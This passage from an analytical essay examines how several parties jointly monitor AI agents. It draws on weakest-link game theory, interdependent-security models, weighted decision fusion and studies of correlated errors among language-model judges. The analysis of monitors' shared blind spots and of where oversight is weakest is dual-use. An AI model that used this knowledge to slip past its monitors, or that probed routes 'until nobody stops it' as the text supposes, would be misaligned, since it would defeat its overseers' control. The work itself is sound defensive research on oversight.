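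Uncertainty about other participants' costs adds to the problem. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link game in which each participant knows only its own cost. Each holds back because another participant may have a high cost and contribute little, and anything contributed above that level would be wasted. Even the best equilibrium is therefore inefficient. If participants can first tell each other their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium, and they do as well as if the costs had been public. This no longer holds if they can only say whether conditions are broadly favourable, because honesty is then not an equilibrium. For AI oversight, this suggests that a vague assurance about monitoring is much less useful than a detailed account of what the monitoring costs, though a company might withhold those details for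 commercial reasons.

Varian's work also suggests that different rules call for different penalties. Under summation, it is enough to make the participant with the lowest cost of effort pay for the losses that others suffer when the system fails. Under the weakest-link rule, several participants have to make an effort at the same time, and a participant that expects full compensation for its losses has less reason to do its part. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better, in which a court sets a standard of care and only participants that fall below it have to pay. The standard also gives everyone the same level of effort to aim for, which helps a group that might otherwise settle on a low one.

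Laboratory evidence supports the main predictions about free-riding, which are that it will be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had subjects contribute to a shared good under each of the three rules, either in sequence or simultaneously. The sequential experiments strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When subjects chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

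Varian's analysis explains why moving in sequence helps under the weakest-link rule. The first mover knows that the other will match it up to a point, so it can safely choose the best level that both will accept. Under summation, moving in sequence can do harm, because the first mover may contribute nothing and leave the work to someone who cares less about the result. The experiment measured how people behave under a rule fixed by the experimenter, whereas companies that share oversight of an AI agent may not agree on which rule applies to them.

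These results complicate a common argument about AI safety, because free-riding mainly affects tasks that follow the summation or best-shot rule. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn that companies and countries may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others spend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise describes each actor as preferring that others bear the cost. Both works present free-riding as a general feature of safety investment, but under a strict weakest-link rule, a participant that contributes nothing gets nothing. If AI oversight followed that rule, the main dangers would be a participant with little to gain and a group stuck at a low level of contribution. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation.

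### When more monitors make a system less reliable

The 99.5% figure for five participants watching the same activity assumes that each tries as hard as it would alone. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) drops that assumption. In its model, team members watch the same system independently, and if they all miss an error, the system crashes and every member incurs a penalty. Each member chooses its own probability of missing an error, and a lower probability takes more effort. When somebody joins the team, a crash becomes less likely at the current level of effort, so the existing members have less reason to be careful, and they try less hard.

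Whether the newcomer makes up for this depends on how the effort of monitoring changes as members relax. If c(π) is the effort needed to keep the miss probability down to π, Cheng shows that a larger team is more reliable only when the elasticity |c″(π)π / c′(π)| is greater than 1. The elasticity measures how sharply the effort of catching one more error falls as members let more errors through. When it is high, members can save most of the effort they want to save by relaxing a little, so they relax no further.

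If the elasticity is exactly 1, which happens when the cost is proportional to −ln π, extra members make no difference. For example, if one member alone would miss 1% of errors, each member would miss 10% in a team of two and about 32% in a team of four, so the team as a whole would still miss 1%. If the cost is instead proportional to −ln π + 4(1 − π), the elasticity is below 1 and extra members do harm. With the same penalty, the share of errors that the team misses rises from about 1.0% with one member to 1.5% with two and 2.6% with four.

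Cheng's result is a mathematical derivation, and AI monitoring may not have either of these cost curves. It does show that we can't multiply the miss rates of monitors tested separately and expect the product to hold once the monitors know about each other. The effect should be weaker for automated monitors, because installing a second one doesn't change how the first one works, although the people who maintain them might become less careful. Cheng also assumes that a crash hurts every member equally. In the price agent case, the shop bears most of the loss, so the developer has little reason to be careful even if nobody else is watching.

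### When others' neglect makes care less worthwhile

A participant may do less because others are doing too little, as well as because others are doing enough, which is free-riding. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains the first case with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

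Their example has two airlines. An airline that does not screen bags has a 0.1 probability of an explosion from a bag it accepted itself. If the other airline does not screen, there is a 0.2 probability that a dangerous bag will arrive from it. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 95. If the other airline screens, an airline saves an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 by screening, so it is worth the cost. If the other airline does not screen, the saving falls to 80, because a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway, and screening is no longer worth the cost.

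There are therefore two equilibria. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 95 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. If neither screens, an airline that starts screening alone raises its expected cost to 295. The published version, *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003), reports that for a wide range of costs and risks, identical participants have the same two equilibria, where either all protect themselves or none do.

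When participants have different costs, a stable outcome can be that one screens and the other doesn't. If screening cost one airline more than 100 and the other less than 80, only the second would screen, and it would still expect to lose 200 to bombs from its partner's bags. A company that carefully checks its own AI agents but accepts instructions from a careless partner's agents may be in a similar position. The analogy holds only if the company can't check what arrives from outside.

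The problem is more severe where a single breach can spread to everyone. A bomb in a bag destroys one plane, but a hacker who gets into one computer can often use it to attack every other computer on the network. If five companies all lack protection and the probabilities stay the same, protection is worth about 81 to the first company that considers buying it in the baggage model, but only 41 in the network model, because the other four can each infect that company. Kunreuther and Heal show that this value approaches zero as an unprotected network grows.

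A few companies can sometimes get the rest to buy protection by committing to it first. Suppose protection costs 60 on the five-company network, a price at which no company would buy it alone. If two companies commit to it anyway, each of the other three has only two unprotected neighbours, so protection becomes worth 64 to it and it buys. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) calls the smallest group that can tip the outcome like this the minimum critical coalition, and shows that it is also the cheapest such group. At a price of 95, however, four of the five companies would have to commit before the last one followed.

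### Is AI oversight a weakest-link problem?

The claim that AI oversight is a weakest-link problem assumes that one failure is enough to cause serious harm, that problems move to wherever oversight is weakest, and that strong participants cannot compensate for weak ones. Each assumption is true of only some problems.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the entire industry. The 272 specialists surveyed put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks if business continued as usual. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale. These are judgements about severity, and they don't show that a single participant's failure would be enough to cause such an outcome.

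The best objection to the premise that the weakest participant decides the result is that many failures stay local. Blomquist and colleagues observe that many of the immediate safety challenges of AI appear first at a local or regional level, as they did in nuclear power, aviation and food. They cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which led to safety improvements in the United States and eventually contributed to international standards. The insurance paper warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could destroy public trust in every developer. Both views can be right, because an accident can do physical damage in one place and still harm the reputation of a whole industry. The premise may therefore hold for the companies' shared reputation but fail for the public's safety.

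Incentives also differ when harm stays local. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang) describes a "weakest-target" game in which an attacker always breaks into the participant with the least protection and leaves the others unharmed. Participants nearly always spend more on protection than would be best for the group, because each tries to be slightly better protected than the weakest. A regulator who mistook this for a weakest-link problem might urge the strong participants to do even more, although their efforts so far had only diverted the attack to someone else.

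The premise that the weakest participant decides the result is most plausible for harm that spreads or can't be undone, such as the theft of a model's weights. The odds can be even worse than this weakest-link rule implies. If each of the five participants faces a separate problem, and all five must succeed to avoid disaster, the group avoids it only 1.3% of the time.

It is reasonable to assume that people who mean to cause harm will seek out the weakest participant. Barbieri and Malueg give the example of an enemy who tries to acquire weapons from the less well guarded of two countries. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can likewise choose the provider that checks least. An AI agent might also find the weakest participant without malice, if it keeps trying different routes to its goal until nobody stops it.

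Accidents, however, happen regardless of where monitoring is weak. The faulty stopping condition in the price agent would have caused the same flood under a strong host or a weak one. Even a deliberate attacker can target the weakest participant only if it knows who that is and can reach it easily. Kunreuther and Heal make this point with burglar alarms. A sign announcing a house's alarm sends burglars to the neighbours. If burglars can't tell which houses have alarms, they have no reason to prefer one over another, and the alarms may deter them from the whole neighbourhood.

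Data on car theft support the second half of that argument. LoJack is a hidden device that helps police recover a stolen car, and thieves can't see which cars have it. Kunreuther and Heal report that a 1998 study by Ayres and Levitt found that an additional device in a high-crime area produced social benefits of up to 15 times its cost. The owners who paid for the devices received less than a tenth of those benefits. If the devices had simply pushed thieves towards other people's cars, the benefits to everyone else would have been much smaller. The analogy to AI misuse is distant. People who misuse AI can compare providers in minutes by sending each the same forbidden request, so refusals are visible in a way that LoJack is not, and displacement is probably a greater risk. Monitoring that users can't see is closer to LoJack.

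The premise matters even if it is only partly true. Suppose a quarter of problems go to the weakest of the five participants and the rest fall at random. The group then detects 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 54% = 43% of problems. This rises to 54% if E's detection rate improves to 50%, but only to 44% if A's improves to 99%. If half of all problems go to the weakest participant, the group detects only 32%. Applying the weakest-link rule to a real case would therefore require estimating what share of problems come from people or agents who can choose which participant receives them.

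Stronger participants cannot compensate for the weakest one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) makes this argument about developers. Even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other companies might still deploy dangerous capabilities. Downloaded models are a similar case because their developers can't monitor private copies.

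Blomquist and colleagues counter this with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members have enough resources and enough to gain to provide a public good whatever others do. A powerful country might set and enforce AI safety standards in its own interest, and others would benefit. Blomquist and colleagues add that countries acting alone may provoke a race that undoes some of this benefit.

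In the example of the five participants, A watches only its own fifth, so its skill does nothing for E's, where the group detects 10% of problems. If A could watch all five fifths as well as it watches its own, and the others carried on as before, the lowest detection rate in any fifth would be 90%. The rate in E's fifth would be 91%, since E would occasionally catch something that A had missed. This would remove the weakest-link problem without any improvement by E. However, A would need access to everyone's activity and enough staff to watch five times as much of it. Cheng's result also suggests that the other four might then watch less, though A alone would still detect 90% even if they stopped.

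Better detection by A cannot make up for E's failure to respond. If only E can switch the system off, and E acts on one warning in ten, the group will stop at most 10% of problems even if A notices every one.

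## Combining reports from participants of unequal reliability

The five participants watching the same activity detected 99.5% of problems because a single alarm was enough. That figure does not account for false alarms. A *central collector* is a body or system, such as the operator of an online marketplace or a national authority, that receives reports from several participants and decides whether to raise an alarm. If it acts on every report, each added participant brings more false alarms. If it waits until three of the five agree, it detects only 60% of problems, far less than A would detect alone. Neither rule uses what the collector may know about each participant's reliability.

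### When a majority is right

The classic argument for counting votes equally is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), each member of a group chooses between two answers. All members have the same probability, above one half, of being right, and their errors are independent. As an odd-numbered group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards 1. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven is right 75% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right.

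When participants are equally accurate, no other rule does better than a simple majority. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves this for language models and gives the example of asking one model the same question several times.

When members differ in reliability, a majority vote can be wrong more often than right even if their average reliability is above 50%. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) describes a group with one member who is always right and two who are each right 28% of the time. Their average is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time because the two weak members outvote the perfect one whenever both are wrong. In a very large group, an average above 50% makes the majority almost certain to be right, however unequal the members are. But only a few organisations can see any one AI deployment, so a collector can't rely on large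 numbers to make up for weak members.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, compare ways of using five advisers, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the best advisers alone. If the group instead follows the two best advisers when they agree and lets the other three settle any disagreement, it is right 92.7% of the time, so the weaker advisers help as long as they can't outvote the two best.

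### Weights for alarms and silences

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how people who share a goal but differ in ability should decide together. The best rule, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state it, is a weighted vote. A member who is right with probability p gets the weight

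w = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is why a weighted vote works. A member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Someone who is right half the time gets zero, since a coin would do as well. A member who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the group should lean towards the opposite of what that member recommends.

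Shapley and Grofman point out that this weight depends only on the member's own reliability. The member's influence on the decision also depends on the rest of the group. If three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third weight is larger than the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow the third member alone. If the first member improves to 65%, its weight rises to 0.62. The first two can then outvote the third when they agree, so a simple majority becomes the best rule.

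This formula doesn't suit AI oversight as it stands. It assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, whereas most sessions with an AI agent are harmless. It also describes reliability with a single number, which can be badly misleading when problems are rare. Suppose 1% of sessions contain a problem. A monitor that is switched off never reports anything, so it is correct for 99% of sessions and would get a weight of 4.6. A working monitor that detects 90% of problems, with a false alarm rate of 5%, is correct for only about 95% of sessions and would get a weight of 2.9.

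Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived a rule that avoids this mistake. They were considering a centre that receives yes-or-no decisions from several sensors. Their rule gives each sensor one weight when it reports a problem and another when it does not. If d is the sensor's detection rate and f its false alarm rate, the weights are:

- for an alarm, ln(d / f)
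- for a silence, ln((1 − d) / (1 − f))

The collector adds up the weights, together with the logarithm of the odds of a problem before anyone reported, and acts if the total is above a threshold. An alarm from a useful sensor raises the total, and its silence lowers it. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, note that a sensor supplies no evidence if it is as likely to report when there is no problem as when there is one. The switched-off monitor therefore gets a weight of zero. (Silence here means that a participant looked and reported nothing, which is different from a missing report.)

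Estimating separate error rates for positive and negative cases can recover more correct labels than weighting participants by overall accuracy. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three simulated annotators missed positive cases more often than they wrongly flagged negative ones. A majority vote recovered the correct label for 79.4% of items, as did a vote weighted by each annotator's overall accuracy. A method that estimated the two error rates separately recovered 88.1%.

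To use the Chair-Varshney rule, a collector needs to know how each sensor performs. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), it also needs the prior probability of a problem and a measure of how harmful false alarms and missed problems are. A collector that can't quantify these can instead set the highest false alarm rate it will tolerate and detect as many problems as possible within that limit. In either case, the rule is optimal only if the collector knows the sensors' error rates and the sensors' errors are independent. The errors of real participants often aren't independent.

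### An example with three reporters

Suppose three reporters watch the same sessions and their errors are independent. These reporters are separate from A, B and C in the earlier group of five, and their rates are also invented.

| Reporter | Detection rate | False alarm rate | An alarm multiplies the odds of a problem by | A silence multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.11 |
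| B | 0.7 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.86 |

If the collector acts on any alarm from A or B, it detects 97.0% of problems and raises a false alarm in 14.5% of harmless sessions. Adding C increases detection to 98.2% and false alarms to 40.2%. In 10,000 sessions, of which 100 contain a problem, C adds about one detection and about 2,500 false alarms.

A two-of-three majority detects 76.6% of problems with a false alarm rate of 4.7%. A alone does clearly better, detecting 90% with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the collector gives B and C the same vote as A, it misses 13 more problems in every 10,000 sessions and avoids only about 30 false alarms.

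The weighted rule starts from the 1% of sessions that contain a problem, which gives odds of 1 to 99. If A and B report a problem and C is silent, the collector multiplies these odds by 18, 7 and 0.86. The result is odds of about 108 to 99, or a probability of about 52% that the session contains a problem. The same calculation gives a probability for every combination of reports.

| Who reports a problem | Probability that there is one |
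|---|---|
| A, B and C | 63% |
| A and B | 52% |
| A and C | 7.5% |
| A only | 4.9% |
| B and C | 1.0% |
| B only | 0.6% |
| C only | 0.05% |
| Nobody | 0.03% |

When B and C report a problem and A doesn't, the probability of a problem stays at about 1%, where it was before any reports, because A's silence offsets B's and C's reports. Majority voting would trigger a response in this case but not when A alone reports a problem, even though a problem is then five times as likely.

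How the collector should use these probabilities depends on how much worse it is to miss a problem than to investigate. If missing a problem is 50 times as bad as investigating, the collector should investigate whenever the probability of a problem is above 2%, which means whenever A reports, whatever B and C do. If missing a problem is 500 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and an alarm from B alone is also enough.

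C's report makes a difference only when the other evidence leaves the decision close. If the threshold is 6%, for example, the collector should act on an alarm from A only if B or C confirms it. This rule detects 73.8% of problems with a false alarm rate of 1.9%. Its detection rate is about three percentage points lower than that of the two-of-three majority, but its false alarm rate is less than half as high.

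A weak reporter therefore does little harm if the collector weights its reports correctly. C's alarm then raises the odds of a problem by only a third. If the collector instead counts all reports equally and investigates after any alarm, a weak reporter does much harm, because C's alarm alone is enough to start an investigation.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six language models with unequal error rates grading other models' answers. It compared an equal vote with a vote whose weights were learned from the judges' grades. The weighted vote was more accurate whenever the judges differed in quality and erred independently.

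The collector could also ask for more than a yes or no. Abdelkader and colleagues explain that a sensor loses information when it reduces its observation to a single bit. The centre usually detects more if sensors send a measure of confidence, although this takes more communication. In AI oversight, C could attach the log entries it found suspicious. The collector could then judge those entries directly and depend less on C's record.

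Errors in transmission may also turn an alarm into a silence or a silence into an alarm, and Abdelkader and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this. If it happened to 10% of A's reports, A's effective detection rate would fall to 0.82 and its false alarm rate would rise to 0.14. An alarm from A would then multiply the odds by about 6 instead of 18. A careless office that summarises other people's warnings could do similar damage, so the collector should weight each report by how reliable it is on arrival, not by the skill of the person who first wrote it.

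### Estimating reliability when problems are rare

In practice, whoever combines the reports rarely knows every participant's error rates. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* observes that these rates are not readily available even for sensors. According to *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016), a centre that doesn't know the sensors' detection rates can fall back on counting alarms. Counting gives every sensor the same weight, so it has the same problems as an equal vote.

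The false alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate when problems are rare, because nearly all alarms are then false. If one session in 10,000 contains a problem, A reports 5.01% of all sessions, which is very close to its false alarm rate of 5%. The false alarm rate f also limits how far the collector should trust an alarm, and the collector can calculate this limit without confirming any cases. Since no detection rate can exceed 1, an alarm can multiply the odds of a problem by at most 1/f, which is 20 for A and 3.3 for C.

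Detection rates are much harder to estimate, because they can be measured only when a real problem occurs. One approach estimates them from agreement between reporters. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. It starts with a guess about which cases are real, perhaps from a majority vote, and estimates each reporter's error rates by comparing their reports with that guess. It then uses those rates to weight the reports and improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

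Grofman and colleagues describe a simpler version that scores each member by how often it agrees with the majority. It assumes that both answers are equally likely, and it fails badly when they are not. In the three-reporter example, with problems in 1% of sessions, A agrees with the two-of-three majority 93.9% of the time. A switched-off fourth monitor would agree 94.6% of the time, and so would appear slightly more reliable than A.

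Dawid and Skene's method avoids that mistake by estimating separate error rates, but it still needs enough real problems to learn from. Suppose the collector has records of a million sessions, 100 of which contain a problem. A and B report the same 63 problems, and by coincidence they also both raise false alarms in about 5,000 harmless sessions. The number of shared false alarms would typically vary by about 70 between sets of a million sessions, so the collector couldn't distinguish the 63 real cases from chance variation. Despite the million records, the collector would know almost nothing about who detects problems.

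Small samples make judges' errors hard to estimate, even when positive cases are common. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, notes that the sets of human-labelled answers used to check language model judges often contain a few hundred items or fewer, which is too few to estimate a full table of each judge's errors. Ahn's method estimates less about each judge, mainly how sensitive its ratings are to quality, and it outperforms Dawid and Skene's method by more as the set shrinks. Shared mistakes can also mislead methods that rely on agreement between judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on one dataset, while a simple majority vote scored 72.0%.

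Another approach is to keep a record of cases whose true answer was later established. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a group in which each expert has answered some checked questions. The obvious method, putting each expert's observed success rate into the log-odds formula, gives infinite weight to an expert who has been right on all five of its checked questions, so that expert could overrule everyone else.

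When there are few checks, Berend and Kontorovich instead analyse a cautious weight, which is the observed success rate minus one half. This keeps a lucky expert from dominating but undervalues an excellent one. Five experts who are each right 60% of the time can outvote one who is right 99% of the time, whereas it would take twelve under the correct weights. Moving safely to the correct weights can require a lot of data. For a group of three, their guarantee requires about 1,700 checked answers from an expert who is right 90% of the time before the group can be 95% sure that the estimated weight is within 1 of the true one. The guarantee is conservative, so fewer checks may often be enough, but an overseer that sees one serious problem a year will never have close to 1,700.

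The confirmed cases may also be a biased sample. A collector that investigates only A's alarms will confirm only problems that A reported, so A will seem to detect everything. To find out what A misses, the collector has to investigate some sessions that nobody reported. In the example, only about one in 3,300 of those sessions contains a problem, and most collectors don't have the resources to check thousands of sessions to find a single miss.

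Planted tests, such as the staged flood at a mock shop, avoid this shortage because their answers are known. Known answers can also be combined with agreement among participants. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled cases to set the starting values for Dawid and Skene's method, which then estimated the error rates of two language models. A collector could likewise use planted problems to set the starting values, then refine the estimates with everyday reports.

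Planted tests are harder to interpret when real problems are rare. If one session in 10,000 contains a real problem and testers plant one in every hundred, about 99% of the problems that staff encounter are tests. Staff may start treating every alarm as a drill. They may also be better at spotting common problems than rare ones. With so few real problems for comparison, testers can't easily check whether the planted ones resemble them.

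### When the weakest reporter is the only witness

Giving a participant's reports a low weight can lead the collector to ignore the only participant able to see a problem. Suppose reporter C is the online shop from the earlier example, and an agent is flooding the shop's website. Neither the developer's monitor, A, nor the hosting company, B, can tell the flood from normal use. If only the shop reports a problem, the weighted rule puts the probability of one at 0.05%, so the collector ignores the only report based on direct evidence.

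The way a collector learns its weights can make this worse. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* proposes estimating each sensor's error rates by comparing its reports with the combined decision. If A's reports largely determine that decision, each flood that the shop reports and A misses will count as a false alarm by the shop. The shop's weight will then fall because it noticed something A couldn't see, making the collector even less likely to accept its next report.

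The remedy is to make weights depend on the kind of problem and on who could have seen it. The calculation that gave 0.05% was wrong because it used C's average rates and treated the silence of A and B as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's competence depends on the type of task, so someone who is usually right may usually be wrong about a particular kind of case. Likewise, a participant who is weak overall may usually be right about a particular kind of case.

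Suppose that floods occur in 0.2% of sessions, and that the shop (C) detects 95% of them and falsely reports a flood in 1% of the other sessions. A and B are equally likely to report whether or not there is a flood, so the collector learns nothing from their silence. When the shop reports a flood, the probability that it is real is about 16%, more than 300 times the earlier figure. These numbers are consistent with C's poor overall record if floods make up a fifth of all problems. C would detect about 26% of the other problems, with a false alarm rate of about 29%, so its reports about them would be worthless.

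*Who can we trust?* (2026) provides some evidence against using so many weights. It let the reliability of language model judges vary with the quality they were assessing, and found that one reliability figure per judge was often enough. However, the judges in such a panel all read the same text. The case for separate weights is stronger when participants see different data, as the shop, the developer and the hosting company do.

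Estimating a separate weight for each kind of problem also takes more data. If a collector has confirmed 100 problems and divides them into ten kinds, it has an average of only ten cases for estimating each detection rate. Information about access can partly make up for this, because the collector can learn which logs each participant holds without waiting for a problem. It should give no weight to silence from a participant that holds none of the relevant logs. It also needs reports that describe what the participant saw, since it can't choose the right weight for a bare "yes".

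A collector can guard against mistaken weights by investigating a random sample of the reports it would otherwise ignore. In 10,000 sessions, the shop would report about 119 floods, of which 19 would be real. If the collector checked 20 of those reports at random, it would find about three real floods on average. C's average rates had implied about one real problem in every 2,100 such reports, so even this small sample would show that the shop's weight was far too low.

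## Shared blind spots and false reports

Weighting reports by their senders' error rates works only if those errors are independent. Suppose reporter B in the three-reporter example replaces its own monitor with a copy of A's. B now reports whatever A reports, so its alarm adds no evidence beyond A's. When A and B report a problem and C is silent, a collector that still uses B's old error rates will put the probability of a problem at 52%, when the correct figure is about 13%.

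Copies can also fail together when they have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of problem that several participants miss because they have the same tools, data or assumptions. A group of five with a shared blind spot can be hardly safer than a group of three.

### Five monitors with a gap in common

Suppose five monitors watch the same activity and each misses 20% of problems. If they err independently, the probability that all five miss a given problem is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose all five share a blind spot that covers 5% of problems, and each independently misses 15.8% (0.15 / 0.95) of the rest. Each monitor's overall miss rate is still 20%, but the probability that all five miss a problem is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁵, or about 5%, which is more than 150 times as high.

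| Number of monitors | All miss, independent errors | All miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

Every monitor scores 80% in both cases, so testers can see the difference only by comparing which problems each one missed.

Adding more monitors of the same kind can't bring the share of problems that everyone misses below 5%, but adding a different kind can, even if it is weak. A monitor that detects only 30% of problems, both inside and outside the blind spot, would lower that share to 3.5%.

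### A limit on averaging

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar limit for monitors that measure a risk instead of answering yes or no. In their Theorem 4.9, each monitor's error has a part that all the monitors share and a part of its own. Averaging the readings cancels out more and more of the separate parts but leaves the shared part untouched. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average of N readings is

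σ² × (r + (1 − r) / N)

which approaches rσ² as N grows. With r = 0.2, five monitors reduce the variance to 0.36σ² and a hundred reduce it to 0.208σ², but no number can reduce it below 0.2σ².

The algebra is correct, but the theorem assumes that all monitors are equally noisy and every pair is equally correlated, which is not true of participants with unequal capacities. At r = 0.2, adding a single monitor with independent errors to an unlimited supply of the others would lower the variance below the limit, to 0.167σ², if the collector weighted its reading correctly. The theorem also assumes that a central collector receives the full readings, but many participants send only an alarm.

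Nagaraj and Lee point out that their limit slows detection but doesn't prevent it, because their monitors take repeated readings and the evidence builds up. A permanent blind spot is closer to their Theorem 4.8, which covers problems that leave no trace in anything the monitors record. If every monitor counts how many files a coding agent deletes and none records which files, adding a hundred more counters won't reveal that the agent has started deleting the wrong ones, but adding a monitor that records which files are deleted could.

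Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, describe their manuscript as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative. Their simulations confirm the formulas but do not measure real monitors. They write that a fifth monitor reading the same audit log as four others achieves essentially nothing, which is true when r is close to 1. At r = 0.2, it still reduces the variance by a tenth, from 0.40σ² to 0.36σ².

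Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the *effective number* of monitors, N / (1 + (N − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r. Researchers who study language models use the same formula, with r as the average correlation between the models' errors. This summary is convenient but can make a group look safer than it is. In the example with the shared blind spot, the correlation is 0.21, so the five monitors are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. That many independent monitors would together miss about 1.3% of problems, while these five miss 5%.

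### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many automated monitors are language models, so it matters how much the errors of different models overlap. The experiments below measure this overlap using exam questions and comparisons between answers. They provide evidence about the models people use to build monitors, but they don't measure how often real monitors miss the same incident.

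The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used published answers to multiple-choice questions to examine cases where two models were both wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

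*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Similarity rose with capability, even when comparing only models from different developers with similar accuracy. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the paper measures similarity as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Zero means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

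The effect is stronger in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five small downloadable models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The results below come from 400 comparisons that all the judges assessed.

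| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 frontier models, different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the five small models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges and slightly improved the majority's accuracy, even though each small model was much less accurate than the frontier models. The three frontier models from different companies still did best. On 300 comparisons from a second dataset on safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. Adding a weak judge can therefore help if it differs from the others, but independence alone doesn't make up for an error rate of one third.

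*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven developers as judges and found serious overlap in their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have failed together on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was worth 2.2 independent judges, and choosing the best model from each developer lowered this to 1.9, so using different developers was not enough to make the errors independent. By the same measure, groups of ten human annotators were worth four to six independent ones.

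*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested whether judges make the same errors because some questions are hard for everybody. It compared the real panel with simulated independent judges who did worse on items that divided human annotators. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the two panels, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, however, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

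The damage also depends on how the collector combines reports. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and so outvoted the models that knew the answer. A collector that investigates after any single alarm would lose much less to shared errors, but it would have to handle every participant's false alarms.

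Predictions show even more overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### When weak participants buy the same monitor

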